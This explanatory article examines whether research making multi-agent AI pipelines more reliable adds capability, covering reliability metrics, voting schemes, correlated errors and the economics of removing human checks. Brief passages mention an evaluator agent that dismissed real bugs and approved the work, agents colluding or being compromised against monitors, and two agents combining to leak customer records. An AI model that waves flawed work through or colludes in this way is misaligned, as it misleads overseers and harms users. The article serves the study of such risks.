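# Capabilities spillover from making multi-agent AI orchestration more reliable

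## What is multi-agent orchestration, and what counts as capabilities spillover?

Multi-agent orchestration means splitting a task among several AI agents and coordinating their work. An agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools, over several steps, to complete a task. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes this process as a loop in which the model plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. In a common arrangement, one agent, the orchestrator, splits the task and delegates the parts to subagents, which each carry out one part and report back. A composed system is one in which the outputs of several agents or AI services feed into one another.

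Systems composed of several agents can fail in ways that single agents cannot, and researchers who worry about accidents want to make them more dependable. But this also makes the systems more useful, because companies can give them longer tasks and check their work less often. Capabilities spillover is the capability or deployment that safety-motivated research adds without aiming to.

### One request, four agents

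Few of the companies that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 deliberately connected agents to one another, but commercial coding tools already launched worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel.

Suppose a company runs a pipeline with an orchestrator, a coding subagent, a testing subagent and a reviewer. A manager asks for a feature that lets customers cancel their subscription from the account page and keep access until the end of the month they paid for. The orchestrator writes a task description and sends it to the coding subagent, which edits the files and reports back. The testing subagent then writes and runs tests. If a test fails, the orchestrator sends the code back to be fixed. Once all the tests pass, the reviewer compares the change with the task description and approves it. The orchestrator then merges the code and tells the manager that the feature is ready.

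Now suppose the orchestrator's description reads "add a button that ends the subscription" and omits the paid-up month. The coding subagent builds a button that cuts off access at once. The testing subagent works from the same description, so it checks that access ends on the click. The reviewer finds that the code matches the description and passes the tests. Customers lose what they paid for, even though every subagent followed its instructions and most people would find the orchestrator's description reasonable. This is an error cascade, in which other agents accept one agent's mistake and pass it on until the whole system relies on it.

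Real systems fail at much the same point. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that the company's orchestrator at first gave subagents short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent studied the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Later stages can't be relied on to correct such mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak of a pipeline with a planner, an executor and a critic, in which a flawed initial plan was the largest single predictor of failure and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received. Such failures are also hard to spot from outside. *OrchestraBench* (2026), a benchmark for orchestration failures, notes that a task sent to the wrong agent still produces a plausible-looking answer.

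A multi-agent system can fail even when no agent has made a mistake. *Agent Mesh* (Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak, 2026) examines 147 incidents on a production platform whose agents write, test and repair software. In one, a correct component failed its test because the test counted events that earlier attempts at the same task had left in a log. No edit to the component's code could have made it pass. In another, two components had a fault, but the platform reopened five for repair, and three that had been working got worse. A verifying agent once made the same tool call fifty-four times in eleven minutes. Every call succeeded, so no error alarm could go off, and the loop ended only when a human killed the run. The researchers diagnosed their own platform, which is a weakness, but in most cases they confirmed the cause by reverting the fix and seeing the failure return.

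### What reliability means

"Reliability" needs a stricter definition than "usually works". *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines it using four dimensions and twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1. The Princeton-based group borrowed ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures have serious consequences.

| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
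|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Outcome; mix of actions; order of actions; resources used |
| Robustness | Does it cope when conditions change? | Tool faults; altered environment, such as new data formats; rephrased instructions |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence tell users when it will fail? | Calibration (does 80% confidence mean 80% success?); discrimination (is confidence higher on the tasks it gets right?); Brier score, which combines the two |
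| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how bad is the result? | Compliance with set constraints; severity of harm when it violates one |

The metrics separate reliability from accuracy, which is the average success rate. For example, to measure outcome consistency, the researchers run each task several times and record $p$, the share of runs that succeed. Each task scores $(2p - 1)^2$, and outcome consistency is the average score across all tasks.

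An agent scores 1 on a task if it succeeds on all five attempts or fails all five, and $(0.2)^2 = 0.04$ if it succeeds on three. A manager would care about this kind of consistency because an agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks is much easier to use than one with a 60% chance on every task.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall reliability score, which averages the other three dimensions, because an average would hide the risk from an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the remaining 1%. They score safety separately, as one minus the product of the probability of a violation and its expected severity.

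The latest version of the study tests 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. An earlier version covered 14 models. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that require web browsing, file handling and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service tasks, including refunds and bookings, and the researchers used only the 26 airline tasks that remained after a check for errors in the answer key. They ran every task five times, paraphrased the instructions, altered data formats and injected tool faults with a probability of 20%.

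Accuracy rose substantially over those two years, but reliability rose only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and close to zero on GAIA. Calibration improved noticeably and recent models broke fewer rules. However, agents that could solve a task still often failed when they tried it again, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

The result warrants caution. The two benchmarks cover only a narrow slice of what agents do, each model ran in only one software setup per benchmark, and the newest model dates from May 2026. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan also concede in *New Paper*, a blog post on the earlier version, that a straight-line projection of their trend would reach perfect reliability in three years. They doubt that projection because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

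The study measured agents one at a time. Its open questions include how errors spread between agents and whether voting helps when agents trained on similar data make similar mistakes. Reliability in this sense also has little to do with an agent's aims. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user never intended.

The gap between what models can do and what they can do reliably matters for spillover because it looks like a bottleneck. If models can already do many tasks that nobody trusts them to repeat, research that closes the gap may make those existing capabilities usable.

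### Two kinds of research, and a blurred line

General reliability work makes composed systems finish more tasks correctly. In *AOrchestra* (2026), the orchestrator compares a subagent's work with the original task's requirements, including edge cases, and delegates again if something is missing. Such a check could have caught the lost clause about the paid-up month. In *Position* (2026), a paper on probabilistic orchestration, the orchestrator keeps a running estimate of the chance that the current code would pass its tests. It updates the estimate by Bayes' rule after each agent's message and calls another agent only when the expected value of the call justifies it.

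Safety-specific composition work is meant to detect, limit or stop harm. Its tools include monitoring (watching agents' messages and actions to flag or block harmful ones), containment (limiting what an agent can reach or change) and circuit breakers (stopping or isolating part of a system after a set number or rate of failures). *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) presents a test bench for such defences. Researchers can take a team of coding agents much like the one above, compromise one member or have several collude, and see whether a monitor stops them. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) found sets of three updates to the software components around an agent that were safe individually and in every pair, but led to a violation when all three were active. It proposes a runtime monitor that predicts risky combinations and checks them before the action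 takes effect.

A rough way to sort a new method is to ask whether anyone would still want it if no failure could hurt anybody. People would still want retries, but hardly anyone would want a detector for colluding agents.

Much of the work is hard to classify. After the incident that damaged three components unrelated to the fault, Shaikh and colleagues changed how their platform traces a fault to its source, and the number of components reopened in that case fell from five to two. The change improves containment because a fault now affects less of the system, and it improves productivity because less finished work has to be reopened.

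Checking agents are just as ambiguous. In March 2026, Anthropic described a coding pipeline in which a planner expands a short prompt into a specification, a generator writes the application, and an evaluator clicks through the running program looking for bugs. Early on, the evaluator would find a real problem, dismiss it as minor and approve the work. An engineer made it more sceptical over several rounds to get better software, but a safety monitor presumably needs the same scepticism.

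The definitions also overlap. Safety is one of the four dimensions of reliability in the Princeton scheme, so a method that reduces wrongful refunds counts as an improvement in both. Hagag and colleagues score defences by how many attacks they stop and how many ordinary tasks the agents still complete, which gives designers of safeguards a reason to care about performance.

### Three routes of spillover

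Spillover occurs most directly when the method makes systems succeed more often. Anthropic's research system, with one orchestrator and several subagents, beat a single agent by 90.2% on the company's internal evaluation. In the 2026 coding pipeline, a lone agent given a one-sentence request for a video game maker produced a broken game, while the planner, generator and evaluator produced a playable one from the same request.

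Both results should be discounted. In the first, part of the advantage comes from using more computation. Anthropic reports that multi-agent systems use about fifteen times as many tokens (units of text) as an ordinary chat, while a single agent uses about four times as many. The second is a single comparison, in which the pipeline cost more than twenty times as much as the lone agent. The benefit can also fade as models improve. With a stronger model, the evaluator became unnecessary overhead on tasks that the generator could now handle alone. Both results show that orchestration methods can add capability, but the engineers behind them were trying to build better products, so the results don't show how much of that capability comes from research done for safety.

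Reliability work can also persuade organisations to grant agents more autonomy. Rabanser and colleagues observe that coding assistants spread widely despite imperfect reliability because a person reviewed the output. Where the agent's output is the final action, they call reliability "a hard prerequisite for deployment", and they suggest that companies set minimum scores before moving an agent from a trial into production. A minimum score that keeps less reliable agents out of production also permits the use of those that reach it. They warn that reliability evaluation could be used to justify "premature deployment". A good score could have that effect by changing what a manager believes about an agent, even if the agent itself has not changed.

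Finally, the research can attract money and attention. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan plan a public reliability index, and they say they hope it will encourage researchers and industry to invest in the problem. Any laboratory can use a benchmark to find weak spots, whatever its makers intended. This route has the least evidence so far, since hoping to attract investment doesn't show that investment followed.

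### The disagreement

One side holds that making composed systems reliable is capability research. On this view, models already have most of the skills that long tasks demand, and unreliability keeps companies from letting them work unsupervised, even without legislation. With more reliable systems, pipelines would grow longer, people would check them less, and the remaining failures would happen with no one watching. Supporters of this view can cite Rabanser and colleagues, who favour the work but expect reliability evaluation to help in "accelerating model development". Developing a method for safety reasons also doesn't restrict who uses it once it is published. The research could easily fail the test of differential development, the principle of speeding up risk-reducing technology relative to risk-increasing technology.

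Supporters of this work reply that companies will connect agents anyway, and that combining safe agents does not guarantee a safe system. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents, neither able to reach a forbidden capability alone, can reach it together. For example, an agent that can read customer records but not send them out could leak them with the help of an agent that can send e-mail but not open the records. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives a similar construction, in which two agents are each safe on every input but unsafe as a pair. If that is right, improving individual agents will never be enough, and somebody has to study the whole system. Supporters add that monitoring and containment target harms that ordinary product work has little reason to look for, such as collusion or a compromised agent, so holding back would leave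 the same pipelines running with fewer defences.

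## How much more can agents do when orchestration becomes reliable?

The argument that reliability research is capability research starts from how errors compound. If a task has $s$ steps that must all be right, and an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability $p^s$. At 99% per step, the agent completes ten steps about 90% of the time, a hundred steps 37% of the time, and a thousand steps 0.004% of the time.

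The agent completes a task of length $s$ half the time when $p^s = 0.5$, so $s = \ln 0.5 / \ln p$, which is close to $0.69/(1-p)$ when errors are rare. The same calculation works for stricter targets, with the target success rate in place of 0.5.

| Success per step | Approximate steps at a 50% chance of success | Approximate steps at a 99% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | fewer than 1 |
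| 99% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 100 |

Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of a feasible task. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% would barely change the score on a benchmark of short questions, but it makes the feasible task ten times longer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues that short benchmarks understate progress for this reason. It also found that real models don't have a constant accuracy per step and may correct their own mistakes, so the formula is a simplification.

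Data on real agents suggest that a constant failure rate is too simple a model. The evaluation organisation METR measures an agent's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the agent succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that each agent has a constant chance of failing per minute of human work, so its success rate would halve each time the task lengthened by a fixed amount. The 80% horizon should then be about a third of the 50% horizon. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), METR's study, found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. Later analyses fitted curves in which the failure rate falls as the task goes on, and Ord gave up the constant rate in 2026.

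A falling failure rate could mean that agents recover from mistakes, or it could come from pooling easy and hard tasks. If half of all tasks carried a 5% risk of failure per step and the other half carried 0.1%, agents would finish 79% of ten-step tasks. A constant rate fitted to that figure predicts 10% success at a hundred steps, but the true figure would be 46%, because agents would still finish most of the easy tasks. The pooled failure rate falls even though the rate within each task stays constant. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that repeated runs of the same tasks can distinguish these explanations, but time-horizon curves can't. The simple formula therefore suits a job made of many similar steps, where one mistake makes the whole job fail.

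### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports on such a job. Its system, MAKER, solves the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With $D$ disks the shortest solution takes $2^D - 1$ moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575. In earlier experiments, leading models could solve the puzzle with five or six disks but failed almost every time with more.

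MAKER gives every move to a fresh agent. The agent receives the overall strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returns the next move and the resulting position, and the next agent starts from there. No agent has to read the growing history of moves, which helps because models become less reliable as their input gets longer.

Several agents answer each step, and MAKER keeps collecting votes until one answer leads every other by $k$. To see how well this works, take the worst case, in which a right answer with probability $p$ competes against a single wrong answer with probability $1-p$. Any sequence of votes that puts the right answer $k$ ahead has a mirror image, with every vote flipped, that puts the wrong answer $k$ ahead. The sequence that ends in the right answer has $k$ more right votes than wrong ones, so it is $(p/(1-p))^k$ times as likely as its mirror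 image. That ratio is the same for every such pair, which means that the right answer wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

For $p = 0.99$, the fraction $(1-p)/p$ is 1/99, so each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong decision about 99 times rarer. At $k = 3$ the system errs about once in 970,000 steps, which gives a million-step task a 36% chance of success. At $k = 4$ it errs about once in 96 million steps, which raises the chance to 99%. This takes about one more vote per step, since the expected number of votes is roughly $k/(2p-1)$, or 3.1 at $k = 3$ and 4.1 at $k = 4$. At $k = 5$, the same agents would have a 99% chance of completing a hundred million steps.

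Weaker agents can do the job too, but they need more votes. The formula requires about ten votes per step for a 90% chance of finishing a million steps when $p$ is 0.9, and about 200 when $p$ is 0.6. When $p$ is below 0.5, adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

Voting is this cheap only when each agent handles a small piece of the task. If an agent handles 1,000 steps at once, two correct attempts have to match on all 1,000, and with 99% accuracy per step, hardly any attempt gets every step right. Under the paper's cost formula, giving each agent 1,000 steps instead of one makes the million-step task more than ten thousand times as expensive.

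Finally, MAKER discards any response that runs past 750 tokens or breaks the required format, and samples a new one. In the tests, about one in a thousand short answers was wrong, compared with about one in ten answers longer than about 700 tokens. Long answers were too rare to change the average error rate much, but they mattered because they clustered on particular steps. If errors had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on one or two of the million steps. Before applying the discarding rule, Meyerson and colleagues counted many more such steps.

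The full run used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning, because its price and accuracy together made it the cheapest proprietary option. Its error rate was low enough that a lead of three votes was sufficient to decide each move. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly, although one step took 18 rounds of voting. A single agent with an error rate of one in a thousand would typically have made a mistake within the first thousand or so moves.

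The result was obtained under narrow conditions. Each prompt contained the strategy, so the agents only had to carry it out. The steps were nearly identical, and the researchers could measure accuracy beforehand because they knew the right answer to each. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program also solves the puzzle, but they wanted a test of execution. They report promising early results on multiplying large numbers with agents that also divide up the task, and they argue that many narrow agents would be safer than one powerful model. The condition most likely to fail elsewhere is that errors are nearly independent. Here, gpt-4.1-mini never failed the same step twice in two trial passes over the same 10,000 steps.

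### When agents make the same mistake

Results on other tasks are very different. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers were correct. They estimated the correlation between the voters' errors, where 0 means the errors are independent and 1 means the voters act as a single voter. Repeated samples from a single model had a median correlation of 1.00, and a majority vote among three of them gained almost nothing. The correlation between open-weight models from different families averaged about 0.6.

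With correlation $\rho$ and single-agent accuracy $p$, even an unlimited number of voters leaves an error rate of

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An agent with 80% accuracy errs 20% of the time, and at a correlation of 0.6 an infinite committee of such agents would still err about 14% of the time.

The table below applies the formula to the 99% agent. The second row uses a correlation of 0.6, which comes from judging tasks, so it is an illustration and not a measurement of any pipeline.

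| Arrangement, with 99% accuracy per vote | Wrong decisions | Steps at a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1 in 100 | 69 |
| Unlimited voters, correlation 0.6 | 1 in 750 | about 520 |
| Independent voters, lead of 3 | 1 in 970,000 | about 670,000 |
| Independent voters, lead of 4 | 1 in 96 million | about 67 million |

Resampling one model probably worked well for MAKER and badly for Li and Hai because the errors were of different kinds. When a model picks the wrong disk once in a thousand tries, another sample is usually right, so voting removes the error. But a model that accepts a popular misconception as true will accept it again, and voting then only increases confidence in the wrong answer.

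Using different models helps less than one might hope. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that 15 models voting together were 84.3% accurate, while the best single model was 90.5% accurate. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *OrchestraBench* cites a similar gap on graduate-level science questions, where at least one agent was right 95.5% of the time but the orchestrated team was right 87.4% of the time.

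*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for the effective number of voters, $N/(1+(N-1)\rho)$, where $\rho$ is now the correlation between votes. At a correlation of 0.5, fifteen votes are worth fewer than two independent ones. Better models may not solve the problem either. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites studies in which more capable models had more correlated errors. More capable models also make fewer errors, so the net effect on a long task could be positive or negative.

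There are some ways around this. When wrong answers scatter over many values, as they can in arithmetic, the right answer can win with less than half the votes. Agents that exchange reasons can sometimes recognise a correct argument for an answer that would have lost the vote. Li and Hai cut losses by 13% compared with a simple majority by setting the number of approvals required according to how serious each kind of mistake was. Taking correlation into account brought the reduction to 16%. These gains are useful but far smaller than the thousandfold improvements possible when agents' errors are independent.

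### Where multi-agent systems go wrong

MAKER's agents communicated little with one another. In most composed systems, agents interpret instructions, share partial results and decide when the work is finished, each of which creates new ways to fail. The standard catalogue of these failures is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). They developed it by closely reading 150 execution records, with high agreement between human annotators, and then applied it to more than 1,600 records from seven frameworks. It has 14 failure modes in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and faulty verification. For example, an agent might ignore what another agent reported, proceed without asking about an ambiguous instruction, or stop before the task is done.

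MAST is a 2025 baseline whose frequencies are out of date, since Cemri and colleagues drew their records from models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the taxonomy to newer models, and incorrect verification was the failure mode that best distinguished failed runs from successful ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, it appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. Repeated steps appeared in 71% of failed runs and 59% of successful ones, so much of that repetition was probably harmless. To get more tasks completed, engineers would do better to improve verification than to eliminate repetition.

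The broad categories of failure look fairly stable. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorts 3,211 failed runs into 26 specific types. A sample of 50 runs was enough to find all the broader categories, while rare types, such as agents that refuse to revise a wrong answer, took thousands of runs to find. But new ways of arranging agents bring new failures. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) reports that when agents hold private information, a team can fail because it never discovers that one member has the needed capability, and MAST has no equivalent category.

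Many failures start with the orchestrator. In *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced failures in four kinds of system, including coding and research teams, and attributed only 32.4% of them to the agents that carried out the subtasks. They also found that models with strong reasoning often did badly as orchestrators, because the accumulating context crowded out the information they needed. Using the strongest model as the orchestrator therefore may not prevent these failures.

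### Extra agents on the same budget

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) holds the computation budget fixed to isolate the effect of teamwork. The latest version, from April 2026, compares 260 combinations of model, benchmark and architecture, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. An earlier version, which Kim and Liu (2026) summarized for Google Research, had 180 combinations, so older figures differ.

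A single agent served as the baseline for four kinds of team. In an independent team, agents work separately and an aggregator joins their outputs without comparing them. A centralised team has an orchestrator that assigns work and cross-checks the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debate. A hybrid team has both an orchestrator and some direct contact between agents. The table shows the change in each team's success rate relative to the single agent's.

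| Benchmark | Single agent's success | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 63% | −11% | −1% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 32% | −35% | 0% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 57% | −70% | −50% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52% | −15% | −3% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34% | +2% | −19% |

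Using a team instead of a single agent changed performance by an average of −0.3% across all the benchmarks and team types, but the results varied widely between tasks. Financial analysis is easy to divide, because one agent can read company filings while another follows regulatory news and a third studies operations. On PlanCraft, which involves crafting items in Minecraft and is harder to divide, every type of team did at least 39% worse than the single agent. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted it in three turns. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and spent its budget on unnecessary messages.

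The study's most quoted figures are that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the text the agents produce, and are easy to misread as counts of wrong answers. Measured by failed tasks, amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times. The average success rates imply a similar ratio of about 1.2 for independent teams, which failed 63% of the time, compared with 53% for a single agent. Centralised teams failed about as often as single agents. The 17-fold figure also has little bearing on MAKER, whose agents work separately but whose votes are compared at every step.

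Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tended to hurt once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks, because coordination adds the same overhead but has fewer failures to fix. This pattern held up best under their stricter statistical tests, in which several other effects lost significance. A low single-agent success rate doesn't guarantee that extra agents will help, as the centralised teams on Terminal-Bench show, and the two coding benchmarks used only 20 tasks per combination. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) supports the general point for questions that require several linked facts, on which single agents did better when thinking budgets were equal.

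If the 45% threshold holds, stronger models will pass it on more tasks, and the advantage of teams at equal token budgets will shrink. But the study's budgets averaged only 4,800 tokens per attempt, and companies can increase theirs. The study shows that coordination is often a poor use of a small budget, but not how much a large team with a large budget could achieve.

### What redundancy can and cannot repair

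Adding agents helps when they supply information the system lacked. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026), in *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, make this precise using the theory of error-correcting codes, which protect phone calls and stored data from noise. They break a task into small true-or-false claims. Some agents judge single claims, and verifiers check small groups of claims together. Any agent can fail to answer, and any message can get lost, but an answer that arrives is always right.

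The example is a four-step proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, with an algebra error in step 3. A separate agent checks each step, but the agents for steps 3 and 4 give no verdict. Three verifiers also check groups of steps. The verifier for steps 2, 3 and 4 times out. The verifier for steps 1 and 4 passes them, which proves that step 4 is sound. The verifier for steps 1, 2 and 3 rejects its group, and since steps 1 and 2 are known to be right, the error must be in step 3, even though the agent for that step gave no verdict.

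Small changes break this, and each needs a different repair. If the verifier for steps 1, 2 and 3 also times out, the flaw stays hidden until someone adds or replaces a verifier. If the agent for step 2 is silent too, the designer can't tell from the failed check whether the flaw is in step 2 or step 3, and has to group the steps differently. If the verdict doesn't reach the agent that needs it, adding verifiers or regrouping steps won't help, because the fault is in the connection. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik prove that no single noise level can represent all of these failures. A pass is also more informative than a failure, because it clears every step in the group at once.

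To predict how a large network behaves, they use density evolution, a method that follows the share of unresolved claims from one round of messages to the next. In the simplest case, each verifier reports whether an odd or even number of claims in its group is true, so it can work out any one claim once it knows the others. The equations then reduce to a classical result from coding theory. If every claim belongs to three groups, every group has six claims, and a share $\epsilon$ of claims has no verdict at the start, the chance $x$ that a message about a claim is still blank changes from round to round as

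$$x_{t+1} = \epsilon\left(1-(1-x_t)^5\right)^2$$

Below a starting share of about 43%, $x$ shrinks towards zero and the network resolves practically everything. At 44% the process stalls, and about 28% of the claims never get an answer. A slight improvement in the agents can therefore take a whole network from partial failure to near-complete success. This is a second way, besides compounding, that a modest gain in reliability could greatly increase what a system can do.

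However, the theory does not cover confidently wrong answers or correlated failures. A proof checker or a compiler comes close to the ideal of a verifier that never certifies a falsehood, but a language model reviewing another model's essay does not, and even software tests can pass incorrect code.

*OrchestraBench* planted five kinds of fault from the MAST catalogue in a chain of calculations performed by Claude Sonnet 4.6. When a tool failed, the agent did the calculation itself and always recovered. When an instruction was ambiguous, it reached the right final answer 30% of the time. It never recovered from corrupted context, conflicting results from subagents or a premature action, and retrying reproduced the mistake. In longer chains, errors also spread to more of the later steps.

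When the researchers gave the agent a trusted value from before the fault, recovery from the hidden faults rose to 67%. It fell back to 8% when they withheld that value and merely asked the agent to correct itself, so nearly all the improvement came from the outside information. The experiment is small and artificial, with one agent playing every role, and errors spread partly because each step is designed to use the previous result. Still, the ranking of faults stayed much the same when the researchers recast the sums as a loan application and when they tried two other Claude models.

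The faulty cancellation button from the earlier example is one of the hidden faults. If the orchestrator leaves the paid-up month out of the task description, ten coding agents working from it will probably build the same faulty button, and a unanimous vote would only make it look safer. Checking the button against the manager's original request would reveal the omission, because the request includes the paid-up month.

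### Capability without a better model

Orchestration can greatly extend what a fixed model accomplishes, provided that the model can already do the individual steps. The small model in MAKER already chose the right move about 999 times in 1,000, and taking a few votes per step let it complete a million moves correctly. This strongly supports the view that unreliability keeps models from using abilities they already have. The result is weaker evidence that reliability research would let models do more ordinary work, because few jobs come with a complete plan and a million nearly identical steps.

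The gain from more reliable orchestration is probably largest for work with many small parts and dependable checks, such as converting files between formats or repairing code that has a thorough set of tests. For this work, a company can use extra computation to complete longer tasks without waiting for a new model. The advantage over a single agent at equal cost is much less certain, and on tasks that are hard to divide, several agents can do worse than one. Adding agents also helps little when a model misunderstands the goal or the agents share a misconception. Progress then depends on a better model or on a source of truth outside the team.

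## Do organisations remove human checks when agent pipelines become more reliable?

More reliable orchestration lets agents work longer without a mistake, but a company gains far more if it also stops asking people to approve each step. Whether it will do so depends partly on how much human time a check takes. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, offer an economic theory of this choice. They treat a job as a fixed sequence of steps and assume the firm wants to minimise the human time it takes.

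A person can do a step by hand, or an AI can do it and a person can check the output. A firm can also give the AI several steps in a row and have a person check only the last output. Demirer and colleagues call this a chain, and call every step before the last one automated because nobody checks its result. For example, a data scientist might define the business question by hand, then let an AI fetch the data, run the analysis and draft a report. The data scientist would check only the draft, then present the findings in person.

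### Why one check can replace several

Suppose a check takes $t$ minutes and the AI gets a step right with probability $q$. If the output is wrong, the worker rejects it and checks again after the AI retries. A step with its own check therefore needs $1/q$ attempts and $t/q$ minutes of human time on average. When one check covers a chain of $n$ steps, all of them have to succeed in the same attempt. If failures are independent, this happens with probability $q^n$, the same compounding that limits long tasks, so the chain takes $t/q^n$ minutes of human time on average.

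The effort needed for each check therefore doesn't depend on how many steps the chain has. An extra step makes the worker more likely to reject the output and have to check again, but it needs no check of its own. Reading a report takes about as long whether the AI only drafted it or also ran the analysis behind it. In practice, a longer chain may need a more careful final check, but Demirer and colleagues note that the firm still has a reason to extend the chain if the extra care costs less than handling the added step separately.

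Consider a task with three steps, each with success rate $q$, where a check takes 4 minutes. Checking every step separately takes $12/q$ minutes, and checking only the end of the chain takes $4/q^3$. The single check takes less time when $q^2$ exceeds one third, which is a success rate above about 58%. At 90%, replacing three checks with one cuts the firm's checking time by more than half, from 13.3 minutes to 5.5.

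A firm can also chain just two of the three steps. With that option, the cheapest arrangement drops from three checks to two at a success rate of 50%, and from two to one at about 62%. With more steps, a firm may remove several checks at once. The table below shows the cheapest arrangement for six equal steps, each of which would take a person 10 minutes.

| AI success per step | Cheapest arrangement | Points at which a person checks | Human minutes per job |
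|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | A person does every step | None | 60 |
| 45% | AI does every step, with a check after each | 6 | 53 |
| 55% | Three chains of two steps | 3 | 40 |
| 70% | Two chains of three steps | 2 | 23 |
| 80% | One chain of six steps | 1 | 15 |
| 90% | One chain of six steps | 1 | 7.5 |

Below 40%, improving the AI changes nothing because a person is still quicker. At 50%, three of the six checks disappear at once because every pair of neighbouring steps breaks even at the same point. Real steps differ in difficulty, so a real firm would probably reorganise one part of a workflow at a time.

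In an example from Demirer and colleagues, a hard step takes a person 6 units of time and an easy one takes 8. AI quality is measured from 0 to 1, and the AI's success rate equals its quality on the easy step and its quality to the eleventh power on the hard one. Below a quality of 0.5, a person does both steps, which takes 14 units. Between 0.5 and 0.92, the AI does only the easy step, and the time falls gradually to about 10.3. Above 0.92, the firm has the AI do both steps in a chain, and the time falls to 4 as quality reaches 1. At 0.92 the AI still fails the hard step more than half the time, but the firm hands it over because rerunning the chain and checking the end result is quicker than having a person do the step.

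### When the last check misses something

In this theory, the final check catches every error, so a failure only means trying again. Real checks miss some errors, as when the reviewer missed the faulty cancellation button.

In the three-step example, suppose the AI gets each step right 90% of the time and a check on one step misses one faulty output in ten. With three checks, about 3.3% of finished jobs contain an error. With a single check at the end that also misses one faulty output in ten, the share rises only slightly, to 3.6%. But mistakes from the early steps may be hard to see in the final product. If the single check misses half of the faulty outputs, about 16% of finished jobs contain an error, while the firm still saves more than 8 minutes per job. The danger of dropping intermediate checks therefore depends heavily on how well a person can judge the earlier work from the end result.

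The person who makes the last check may also know less. In the long-run version of the theory, firms redraw jobs and pay only for the skills each job needs. The worker on a chain needs only the skill to check its last step, so a firm could hire someone cheaper who couldn't do the earlier steps and might not be able to notice when they had gone wrong.

### Signs of chaining in existing work

Demirer and colleagues tested the theory on two datasets. The first is O\*NET, a US government database that lists about 18,000 tasks in more than 850 occupations. The researchers took labels for the tasks AI could speed up from earlier research, and used millions of conversations with Anthropic's Claude to identify the tasks people gave it. O\*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so they had a language model propose one. The second dataset covers 525 groups of business processes, such as procurement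 and order management, whose 13,482 steps practitioners had listed in order. Its data on AI use are limited because the researchers copied each label from the most similar O\*NET task.

In both datasets, the steps that AI carried out clustered more than chance would explain. However, the runs of consecutive AI steps were short, averaging 1.45 steps in O\*NET and 1.16 in the business processes, and most consisted of a single step.

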